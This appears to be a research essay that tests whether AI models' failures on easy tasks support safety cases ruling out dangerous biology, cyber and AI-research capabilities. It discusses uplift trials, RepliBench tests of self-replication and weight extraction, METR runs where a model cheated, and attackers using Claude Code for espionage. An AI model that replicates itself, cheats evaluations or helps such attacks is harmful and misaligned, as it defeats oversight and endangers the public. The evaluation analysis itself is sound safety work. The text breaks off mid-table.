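Novices without AI scored 5% on the VCT, about what they would get by guessing on a question with four statements, which has 16 possible answers.

The novices with AI did worst on molecular biology, where the experts did best. But this reversal is better evidence about the novices than about the models, which scored 49% on that test when working alone. An evaluator who tested only novices with AI would have underestimated what a better user could get from the same models. The comparison is rough, since only ten novices worked on these question sets.

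The training a task seems to require can also be a misleading guide to its difficulty. Zhang and colleagues included a virology design problem that they describe as expert-level. Novices scored 58% on it without AI and 53% with AI, probably because the researchers had given both groups the published paper behind the task. The problem may well be expert-level for someone who has to find that paper first.

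SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has since tested a pre-release model that scored higher on the VCT than any other model it had tried. Scores above the expert average undermine the first premise of the inability argument, that the model fails the proxy task. The model still gets some questions wrong, but experts also get most of the VCT wrong, so their average score is little help in predicting which questions the model will miss.

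### Protocols, figures and sequences

A single biology score can hide large differences between skills. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) tested models on more than 1,900 tasks in *LABBench2*, which separates skills such as finding a paper, reading a figure, spotting an error planted in a protocol, looking up a database record and working with DNA sequences. They moved away from textbook recall to measure useful research work.

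In some results, the tasks that were harder for models would probably be harder for people too. Models read figures and tables well when they received the image itself, did worse when they had to locate it in the full paper, and did worst when they had to find the paper first. Each added step is also more work for a person.

Expert difficulty predicts the results on sequences less well. Models did fairly well at judging properties of a whole sequence, such as its complexity, and worst at finding or editing an exact stretch of a long sequence. Laurent and colleagues note that models make these mistakes even when the operation is conceptually simple, and that people use purpose-built software for such work. Yet models had already passed the human score on an older set of questions about planning DNA cloning experiments, which the same group calls very difficult.

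This looks like an inversion, but nobody has tested whether it is one. Laurent and colleagues tested only models on the new sequence tasks, and they warn that the human scores on the older cloning questions have weaknesses. Sequence scores also rose substantially when models could run code, so a failure without tools may reflect poor elicitation.

In BixBench3, Koch and colleagues looked at longer work. They gave 13 models the raw data from 20 published studies, along with instructions on which methods to use, and checked whether the models could reproduce 138 of the studies' results. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 48%. The number of analysis steps between the raw data and a result is a crude stand-in for human difficulty:

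| Steps from the raw data | Results reproduced, average of all models |
|---|---|
| One | 30% |
| Two | 44% |
| Three or more | 24% |

Models succeeded least often on the longest chains, as the shared-order assumption predicts. But they reproduced second-step results more often than first-step ones, even though each second-step result builds on a first-step one. The mix of studies may partly explain this. Small errors may also prevent a match on a large table of raw counts but matter less in the summary that comes from it.

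Which studies were hard also varied between models. The rank correlation between two models' scores across the 20 tasks ranged from −0.27 to 0.99. Some of that spread is chance, but it suggests that one model's failures can be a poor predictor of another's. Some failures had little to do with biology. Claude Opus 5 lost marks on three tasks because it formatted some files incorrectly.

### The clearest reversal

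*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of experts and models on practical tasks. The experts were biologists with at least two years of Python programming and a PhD or equivalent experience, and they had up to five hours for each task. Eight models attempted the same three tasks ten times each.

| Task | Experts' mean score (0 to 1) | Models |
|---|---|---|
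| Designing DNA fragments | 0.33 ± 0.12 | One model perfect, though it refused over half the samples |
| A dual-use design problem with no published method | 0.22 ± 0.07 | Weakest task overall |
| Programming a laboratory robot to assemble DNA | 0.20 ± 0.09 | Two models perfect |

The experts did worst on the robot task, but two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got it right in every run. Experts found the dual-use problem almost exactly as hard, but models did worst on it. An evaluator with only the expert scores could not have told which of the two tasks a model was likely to fail.

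We can be less certain that experts find the robot task harder than designing fragments. Only 9 experts completed the robot task and 12 the fragment task, and the difference between their scores could easily be due to chance. The scores also depend on which experts took part. Some of their errors were in programming, and an engineer who writes scripts for laboratory robots every day would presumably have done better.

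Refusals can distort which tasks look hardest for models. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every attempt at the dual-use problem, and Liu and colleagues corrected the scores for this. But Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zero on their virology design problem. If evaluators count refusals as failures, models will tend to look least capable on the most dangerous tasks, whether or not they could do them. Such failures would be weak support for an inability argument. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of the novices with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

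Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. An older model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, wrote the scripts while a person set up the robot and passed error messages back to the model. The DNA assembled correctly in all three experiments. The model did better here than in simulation, probably because in simulation it did not always check its own work.

### What category scores can show

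A direct test of the shared-order assumption would compare how hard each question is for experts with how hard it is for models. No such comparison seems to exist for biology tests of dangerous capability. ABC-Bench comes fairly close, but each of its tasks consists of up to ten variants of one problem, so it effectively compares only three items.

The closest larger comparisons use other kinds of questions. On the medical licensing exam discussed earlier, human and model difficulty were barely related. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) used models' passes and failures on several general question sets to estimate how hard each question was for them. These estimates correlated weakly and positively with human measures of difficulty, such as whether a question needs simple recall or extended thinking, on ARC's science questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder academic test,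 the correlations were mostly absent or negative. These results give no reason to assume that biology troubleshooting is different, though it could be.

Category averages can show that expert difficulty can be a poor predictor of what models get wrong, as it is for the robot task. But they can't establish that it is a good predictor, because models and experts could agree on which categories are harder and agree much less on which questions are harder within each category, as models and children did in LEVANTE-bench.

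### From answers to the laboratory

AI clearly helps novices with written and computer-based biology tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' study, it raised their accuracy across eight sets of computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. CSIS reports that in a UK AI Security Institute study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol as people with only the internet.

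*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether this carries over to physical work. In this randomised trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked independently on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. The tasks used harmless materials and together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of the participants could use the internet but not AI, and the other half could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Hong and colleagues chose these models for their high scores on the VCT, ProtocolQA and cloning questions.

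Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The table compares the results with the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

| Task | Expected without AI | Expected with AI | Actual without AI | Actual with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | – | – | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
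| Molecular cloning (core) | 59% | 86% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | – | – | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 19% | 40% | 7% | 5% |

The planning assumptions were wrong about which tasks novices would find hard. Cloning was expected to be the easiest core task, but novices working without AI succeeded at it only a third as often as at cell culture. Hong and colleagues had thought cell culture might be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Evaluators who rely on experts' guesses about how hard threat tasks are could make the same mistake.

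Hong and colleagues also wrongly assumed that AI would help more with cloning than with cell culture. They expected it to raise success rates by 27 percentage points in cloning and five in cell culture. AI brought no improvement in cloning, and its clearest benefit was in cell culture. That gain narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. Models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for cloning, which resembles the weakness that Laurent and colleagues found.

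The success rates are an imperfect measure of difficulty because participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, and the RNA task did not open until session 23. The rates for separate tasks also don't show how many people could complete the whole sequence. With AI, about 12 people completed cloning and 14 completed virus production, but only four completed all three core tasks.

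The trial is some evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but it does not rule out a substantial effect. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.6. Participants with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

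Better use of the models might have helped too. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, so more use alone might not have been enough.

These results also predate the models that developers now have to assess. The errors with sequences, for example, may now be less of an obstacle, since one 2026 model scored perfectly on ABC-Bench's fragment design when it did not refuse. A novice's failure in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do with a current model, and even weaker evidence about what a trained biologist could do, since the biologist can supply practical skills that the model lacks.

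### What developers still rule out

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. The news article *Behold Mythos!* reports that the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model for such weapons, so the CB-1 treatment was at least partly a precaution.

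For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic went further and judged that the model does have CB-1 capabilities, but still ruled out CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic also treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. For both models, Anthropic no longer relies on the model being unable to help with known weapons and has to rely on safeguards instead.

Human difficulty gives little support to the remaining claim, that the models cannot replace rare experts, because models already outperform experts on several tests that experts find hard. An outside review by MCNAIR found that Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 focused on whether the model could substitute for expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up, and relied on evaluations that require a lot of human work. The most recent automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. The novices' failures in the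 laboratory trial also give the claim little support, because CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, which can hire people with the practical skills.

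## Why do models fail some things that people find easy?

In ABC-Bench, two models wrote perfect instructions for a laboratory robot, a task on which PhD-level biologists averaged 0.20 out of 1. Yet in early 2025 the best models still often clicked in the wrong place on a screen. Researchers say a model has a jagged profile when its abilities are far above human level in some tasks and far below it in others. An inability argument fails if the model is weak at the proxy task but strong at the threat task. Evaluators who know what causes the weaknesses have a better chance of avoiding such proxies.

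The term "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some consultants could use GPT-4, and others worked without AI. On 18 realistic tasks, such as proposing a new shoe and planning its launch, those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster. On another task, which required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes, those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The researchers called the frontier of AI's abilities jagged because tasks that look equally hard can fall on opposite sides of it.

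*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) takes the experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues to show that whether AI can automate a piece of work does not correlate with how hard people think the work is. The experiment does not support a claim that broad. Dell'Acqua and colleagues picked the spreadsheet task because they expected GPT-4 to get it wrong, so the result shows that exceptions exist but not that they are common. They also tested people using a model rather than the model alone, and some of those people trusted a bad answer.

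### Easy compared with what?

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric concept", because a model looks jagged only where its strengths and weaknesses differ from ours. People's abilities are uneven too. Most adults can instantly pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, although the multiplication needs far less computation. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this point, now known as Moravec's paradox, in 1988. Recognising a face feels easy because human vision evolved over millions of years. Reading a paragraph feels easy after ten years of school, and finding a file feels easy to someone who does it every day. A model has none of this history, and its abilities come from a different one.

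In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) objects to the evolutionary part of this account because AI has steadily matched or overtaken people at recognising faces, producing language and other skills that evolution favoured. Coey is right that a skill's long evolutionary history does not stop a model from learning it, but evolution explains only why people find a task easy. Whether a model does poorly at it depends on the model's design and training, and for faces and language, developers had enormous numbers of photographs and sentences to train on.

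Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure the unevenness. For each task, they compare the model with a human population:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

They cap z, for example at ±3, so that one extreme result does not outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of z across the tasks. A model that is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below, has a J of 0. Their worked example uses the AIME, a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

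| | Human average | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (out of 15) | 6.24 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Jaggedness index | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank in about the top 3% of people who take the AIME, a mathematics competition, and the bottom 16% of people on the puzzles. This comparison understates the gap because people must do well in earlier rounds to qualify for the AIME. The model's mathematics score would stand out much more among ordinary adults.

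Some of the fall in J from one model to the next occurs because the tests have a maximum score, though Morris and colleagues read the fall as a profile becoming smoother. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and a J of about 0.47, however uneven its abilities were on anything harder. An index like this, based on a fixed set of tests, will tend to fall as models approach perfect scores. Morris and colleagues present the numbers only to illustrate the method and leave the measurement of real models to later research.

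A high index also does not imply that a model departs from the human order of difficulty. A model that is far above people at arithmetic and somewhat below them at proofs is jagged, but it still does better at arithmetic, which people find easier. Inability arguments are weakened only when the model is weak at tasks people find easy.

### Shapes and space

Vision is the usual example of such a weak point. The clicking errors mentioned above made models' horizons in computer use far shorter than in programming. In LEVANTE-bench, models did worse at mentally rotating flat shapes than solid ones, the opposite of the pattern in children.

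The ARC puzzles are less clear evidence, although Morris and colleagues list them under visual reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A person sees at a glance that a shape has moved or filled in. A language model usually receives the same grids as rows of numbers and has to reconstruct the shapes before it can look for a rule, so a wrong answer could come from either step.

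Models do some visual tasks well. In LABBench2, they read scientific figures well when given the image but struggled more when they had to find the figure first. When a threat task is mostly text and code, weak spatial perception is a reason to distrust a proxy that involves screens, diagrams or grids, because that weakness could make a model fail the proxy without affecting its performance on the threat task.

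### Training on answers a program can check

Developers improve reasoning models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the approaches that succeeded more likely. This suits mathematics and programming, where a check can take seconds. Morris and colleagues suggest that this training may make models more jagged, because it improves particular skills and leaves others unchanged.

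If so, progress should have sped up mainly on the kinds of work that developers train models to do. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of pace in four measures. Three (a general capability index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index) showed strong evidence of acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, with progress roughly two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among other models. The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted the data best. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools.

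Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML and attributes this to developers not aiming their training at conditions like WeirdML's. That is plausible, but it means that checkable answers are not enough to produce a speed-up, since a program scores WeirdML just as it scores a mathematics test. A speed-up seems to depend on whether a developer has trained on something similar. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change of pace.

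OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research, supports the same conclusion. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. Engineers can test inference code, so whether a program can check the work does not alone explain these failures. The agents may have failed because the code is peculiar to OpenAI, or because the tasks are harder for everyone.

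### Judgment and slow feedback

Some work can't be checked quickly. A researcher who chooses a direction for a project may wait a year to learn whether it was a good choice. People develop this judgment over a career from a few slow, ambiguous results, whereas reinforcement learning needs a great many quick ones.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on tasks relevant to whether AI can speed up AI research. The models did very well on tasks whose results a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

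The new estimate, a doubling about every 110 days, is rapid but not clearly a change in pace. In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or every 109 days on its older set of tasks. Because revising the tasks moved that estimate by 20 days, the difference between 89 and 110 days is weak evidence about whether progress has slowed.

The models did much worse on the tasks that call for judgment. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did less well than people. But Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

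Neither task is as easy for people as recognising a face. METR's researchers design evaluations for a living, and it would help to know how many of their own first drafts they find useful. But model failures can depart from the human order of difficulty even on tasks that aren't easy for everyone. Scoring an argument presumably takes a qualified person far less than a week, so a model that does it badly but completes a week-long programming project has failed the task that takes people less time.

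It is hard to say how far this goes, because METR has only a few judgment tasks and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Nobody can yet fit a curve to this kind of work with so little data. METR's Matt Putz called such tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

Ordinary work inside AI companies is a mixture of the two, and models do worse on it than on METR's tasks. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates from company data that the horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam thinks that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to mark them.

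I would not put the whole difference down to mess and judgment.

The 33-fold gap has other likely causes. METR found that maintainers worked 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors, so if OpenAI's times come from staff who know the code, that difference alone could explain much of the gap. One reanalysis of METR's data also estimated that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too high. Some of the requests may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

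### Losing track of earlier steps

Models can also fail because they lose what they worked out a few minutes earlier. The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to discover both by making moves and watching what happens. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* contrasts ARC-AGI-3 with the two earlier sets, which tested "passive" reasoning on fixed grids.

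OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet it scored poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to memory. The score tripled after OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed its history when that grew too long. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

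A person who forgot every conclusion after each move would do badly at these games too. The model's apparent weakness at simple puzzles therefore came largely from the software around it, and was partly a failure of elicitation. Software also affected the score of a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the organisation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the model reached 99.9% with an adapter for its developer's own interface.

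This kind of failure can mislead evaluators because it depends on how a task is structured rather than how difficult it is. A short game with many moves may require a model to keep track of more than it can, while a much harder problem may not if the model can work through it in one stretch.

### The wording of a question

Small changes in the wording of a question can also change a model's answer. OpenAI's o1, for example, did better at METR's document search once the instructions no longer contained a misleading phrase. Similarly, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network misidentify it.

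In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. They compared the models' errors with how difficult people expected each item to be. On average, the models did better on items that people expected to be easy, but even the newest models had no range of easy items on which they made no mistakes. The newer models were more consistent than earlier ones when the prompt was reworded, though some variation remained at every level of difficulty.

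The newer models also declined to answer less often than the early ones and gave plausible wrong answers instead, which makes errors on easy items harder for a user to spot. The models in the study date from 2023 and before, so its error rates are out of date, but the pattern it found still describes the problem for inability arguments well. Human difficulty predicted average performance, yet a model could fail an easy item for reasons unrelated to its difficulty.

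### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so their strengths and weaknesses are not a random collection. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places many benchmarks on a single scale, using a method that resembles item response theory but with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Epoch AI also reports that scores in research-level mathematics, coding, visual understanding and common-sense reasoning all rose over about a year to mid-2025.

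This is good evidence of a strong common factor, and it fits the finding that METR's horizons behave much like a general ability score. It is also some reason to take easy failures seriously, because a model that does badly across many varied tests is probably weak in general, and so less likely to manage a hard threat task.

The common factor has less to do with human difficulty than it may seem. All scores could rise together even if models learned the tasks in a very different order from people, such as learning to prove conjectures before learning to control a cursor. A Guttman scale based only on models has the same limitation.

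Benchmark scores also agree partly because developers improve mathematics, vision and coding every year. Scores in all three would rise together even if the skills were unrelated. A high score on a common scale also does not guarantee good results on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's capability index, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

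### Are the gaps closing?

Individual gaps have closed quickly. GPT-3 was unreliable at simple arithmetic in 2020. In 2024 several leading chatbots miscounted the r's in "strawberry", largely because models read text in chunks rather than letter by letter, but reasoning models soon learned to avoid the error by spelling the word out. The ARC puzzles show the same pattern on a larger scale, because their designers look for problems that people can solve and current models cannot.

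| Puzzle set | Released | Results |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 41%, Gemini 3 Pro 75% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Best competition entry 24% in 2025, 91% in 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports, from the announcement of 4 December, that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. The teams built their entries for these puzzles, so the scores do not show how a general-purpose model would do. The results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games designed to expose what models lack, do come from general-purpose models. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% on the games with a special setup, less than a year after their release.

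New gaps have appeared as old ones closed, but puzzles can't show how many remain. Designers who search for tasks that models fail will find some as long as any exist, so the results depend on the search as well as on the models. Coey argues that the gap between models' best and worst performance is growing, because the best keeps improving while every model still makes basic mistakes somewhere. Google's worked example suggests the opposite, but it uses two fixed tests on which models were approaching full marks. Models are not yet close to full marks on METR's week-long tasks, where the gap between their performance on checkable work and on judgment is wide.

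Naam's figures suggest that the gap between models' time horizons on benchmarks and on real work is widening. A 33-fold difference in horizon is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's latest pace if horizons on real work grew as fast as those on benchmarks. But between June and October 2026, the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the benchmark horizon extrapolated from METR's chart.

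Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, though they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might train itself out of its weaknesses. Coey concludes that, either way, judging a model with such uneven abilities by its worst performance is less cautious than it seems, because worst performance is a lagging indicator. By the time a model no longer fails anything that people find easy, it will be far beyond human level at most other things.

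## If a model fails an easy step, does that show it cannot do the dangerous task?

Several published safety arguments use a model's failures at easier tasks as evidence that it cannot do the dangerous one. They differ in their assumptions about which tasks are harder and in their margins for error.

Goemans and colleagues set out the most explicit version, a template for a safety case (a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable). They start from risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a person without technical skills uses an AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests the AI model on two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. The inability claim holds if the AI model cannot raise the unskilled person's results to the level of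 a cybersecurity apprentice.

The inference mentioned earlier, that a model which fails the easiest routes to harm will also fail the harder ones, relies on human difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute's results partly support it, since models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about two years before expert-level ones. But the margin is only one level of skill and applies to average scores. A model can average below an apprentice and still do a few things that no apprentice can. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that combined scores may not capture everything a model can do in the world. They also leave new kinds of attack out of the tests and rely on developers to watch for them after release.

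METR compares a model's measured time horizon with the horizon a threat would require. In November 2025 METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Using aggressive assumptions about OpenAI's progress over the next six months, it projected a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and allowed up to 20 hours for other ways of extrapolating. METR judged even 20 hours too short for the two threats it was considering. One was AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and the other was "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run without human control.

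The 20-hour allowance looks generous at about seven times the measured horizon, but Claude Opus 4.6, from a different developer, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, close to METR's worst case for OpenAI two months later. The report also doesn't give a horizon at which either threat would begin, so how far 20 hours is from real danger is a matter of judgment.

METR supported that judgment by noting that agents which solved hour-long coding problems also made catastrophic errors in easy jobs, such as stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. These failures are decent evidence against rogue replication, because a system that has to earn its own money needs many of the skills used to run a small shop. They are much weaker evidence about AI research, which doesn't involve managing stock. For AI research, METR argued separately that people would have to review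 and correct the model's code, and that this alone would probably take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in March 2025 had two danger levels for AI research. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic would treat both levels as ruled out until a model could perform a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours.

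This argument is good for the researcher's job, which consists largely of such tasks. It is weaker for acceleration, which might come from a model that is excellent at a few kinds of work and poor at the rest. Barnett and Thiergart object more generally that a warning sign and the dangerous ability may arrive together, for example if one improvement in training produces both. The gap between a day's task and a researcher's whole job is wide in human terms, but it gave little extra time. By December 2025, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, already within the two-to-eight-hour range.

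### A separate task or a necessary step

Goemans and colleagues accept a proxy task if it resembles a step that the attack requires, or if it predicts success at such steps for some other reason. How strongly a model's failure on the proxy counts as evidence depends heavily on which condition the task meets.

If the failed task is not part of the threat, the failure is evidence that the model cannot do the dangerous task only if we assume that tasks harder for people are also harder for models. A single exception is enough to break that inference. In METR's suite, among tasks that take people more than a minute, roughly a quarter of pairs probably have the opposite difficulty order for models.

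A necessary step is different. If a model has to complete the step itself, its chance of completing the whole operation cannot be higher than its chance at that step, however hard or easy people find it. Take an invented operation with five necessary steps. The model has a 90% chance at each of four steps and a 5% chance at the fifth. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all five is

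0.9⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 0.033

or about 3%. If a person reliably does the fifth step instead, only the other four matter, and the chance is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

| Who does the weak step | Chance of completing the operation |
|---|---|
| The model, in one attempt | 3% |
| The model, in up to 14 independent attempts | 34% |
| A person who succeeds 90% of the time | 59% |
| A person who always succeeds | 66% |

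The same test results can therefore support an inability argument about a model acting alone but not one about misuse. If a model fails a trivial step, there is good reason to doubt that it could act alone. But the easier people find the failed step, the less the failure protects against misuse, because almost any accomplice could do an easy step for the model.

For misuse, the evaluator has to compare how a person does with and without the model. Suppose the person always manages the weak step but has only a 20% chance at each of the other four. Alone, the person would succeed about once in 600 attempts. With the model doing those four steps, the rate rises to about two in three, even though the model would nearly always fail by itself. If the person is as bad at the weak step as the model, their chance together is only about 3%, the same as the model's alone. This is one reason physical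 laboratory work still offers some protection against novices, who cannot supply the practical skill that a chatbot lacks.

Even when a model acts alone, a step it is weak at may not stop it for long. The 34% in the table assumes that a failed attempt does no damage and that the model can see it failed. Repeated attempts at one task are usually far from independent, so retrying would often help less than the table suggests. The model could also find a route that avoids the step, or pay a person to do it. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails every component might learn the missing skill from information it comes across during the task.

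A model that fails all ten independent trials of a step could still have a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence, rather than 5%. That would raise its chance of completing the whole operation from 3% to 17%. Supporting a limit of 5% at the same confidence takes 59 failures in a row. These trials should use varied versions of the step, because 59 runs of a single version would mostly repeat one result.

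### An uneven profile across one threat

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tests the components of autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers. It has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining money and computing power, extracting a model's weights, installing a copy, and keeping the copy running for long periods. The best of the five models the institute tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families when it had ten attempts at each task, and in nine families on the hardest versions of the tasks.

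Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of systems with simple protections. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some services require and to set up copies that would run reliably. The institute concluded that these models did not pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, but that they could do many of the steps involved and were improving quickly.

An identity check is easy for a person with a passport but may stop a model completely. A human accomplice could get the model past it in minutes. An unskilled accomplice would help much less with keeping a system running for months, which is hard for engineers too. RepliBench is therefore stronger evidence that these models could not replicate alone than that they could not replicate with human help. Multiplying its task-family scores would not give the probability of replication, because a model may need only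 one of several ways to get money or computing power.

### People at the decision points

The difference between autonomous action and misuse mattered in practice in 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation, which the company detected in mid-September, in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the agent carried out 80–90% of the work, from studying the targets to collecting their data.

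People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points per campaign. The agent needed this supervision because it sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it had uncovered. Anthropic called such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The attackers succeeded against only a few of their targets.

An evaluator who saw those errors in testing could have correctly argued that the agent was unlikely to run such a campaign reliably by itself. But that would not have ruled out an attack by a group with staff to check the agent's output. GPT-5.2-Codex, a later OpenAI model, completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios when it worked alone, and that result would have been misleading in the same way.

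The attackers in the espionage case were skilled, so the case does not show what novices could do with the same agent. The 80–90% figure is a share of the work, and the rest may have included the hardest decisions.

The same problem arises in AI research. In early 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low because the model could not fully automate the work. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that this is not enough, because research could still speed up massively if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. People would then do the step the model is weak at, and AI companies already employ people who do it.

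### Failures with other causes

Before a failure can support either kind of claim, the evaluator has to show that it came from a lack of ability. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much this can matter. METR reviewed failed runs by an early version of the model and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the model did not have. It also found 14 runs in which the model had cheated, and it scored those as failures. METR then recalculated the model's time horizon with these tasks and runs treated differently.

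| How METR treated the runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 2 hours 42 minutes |
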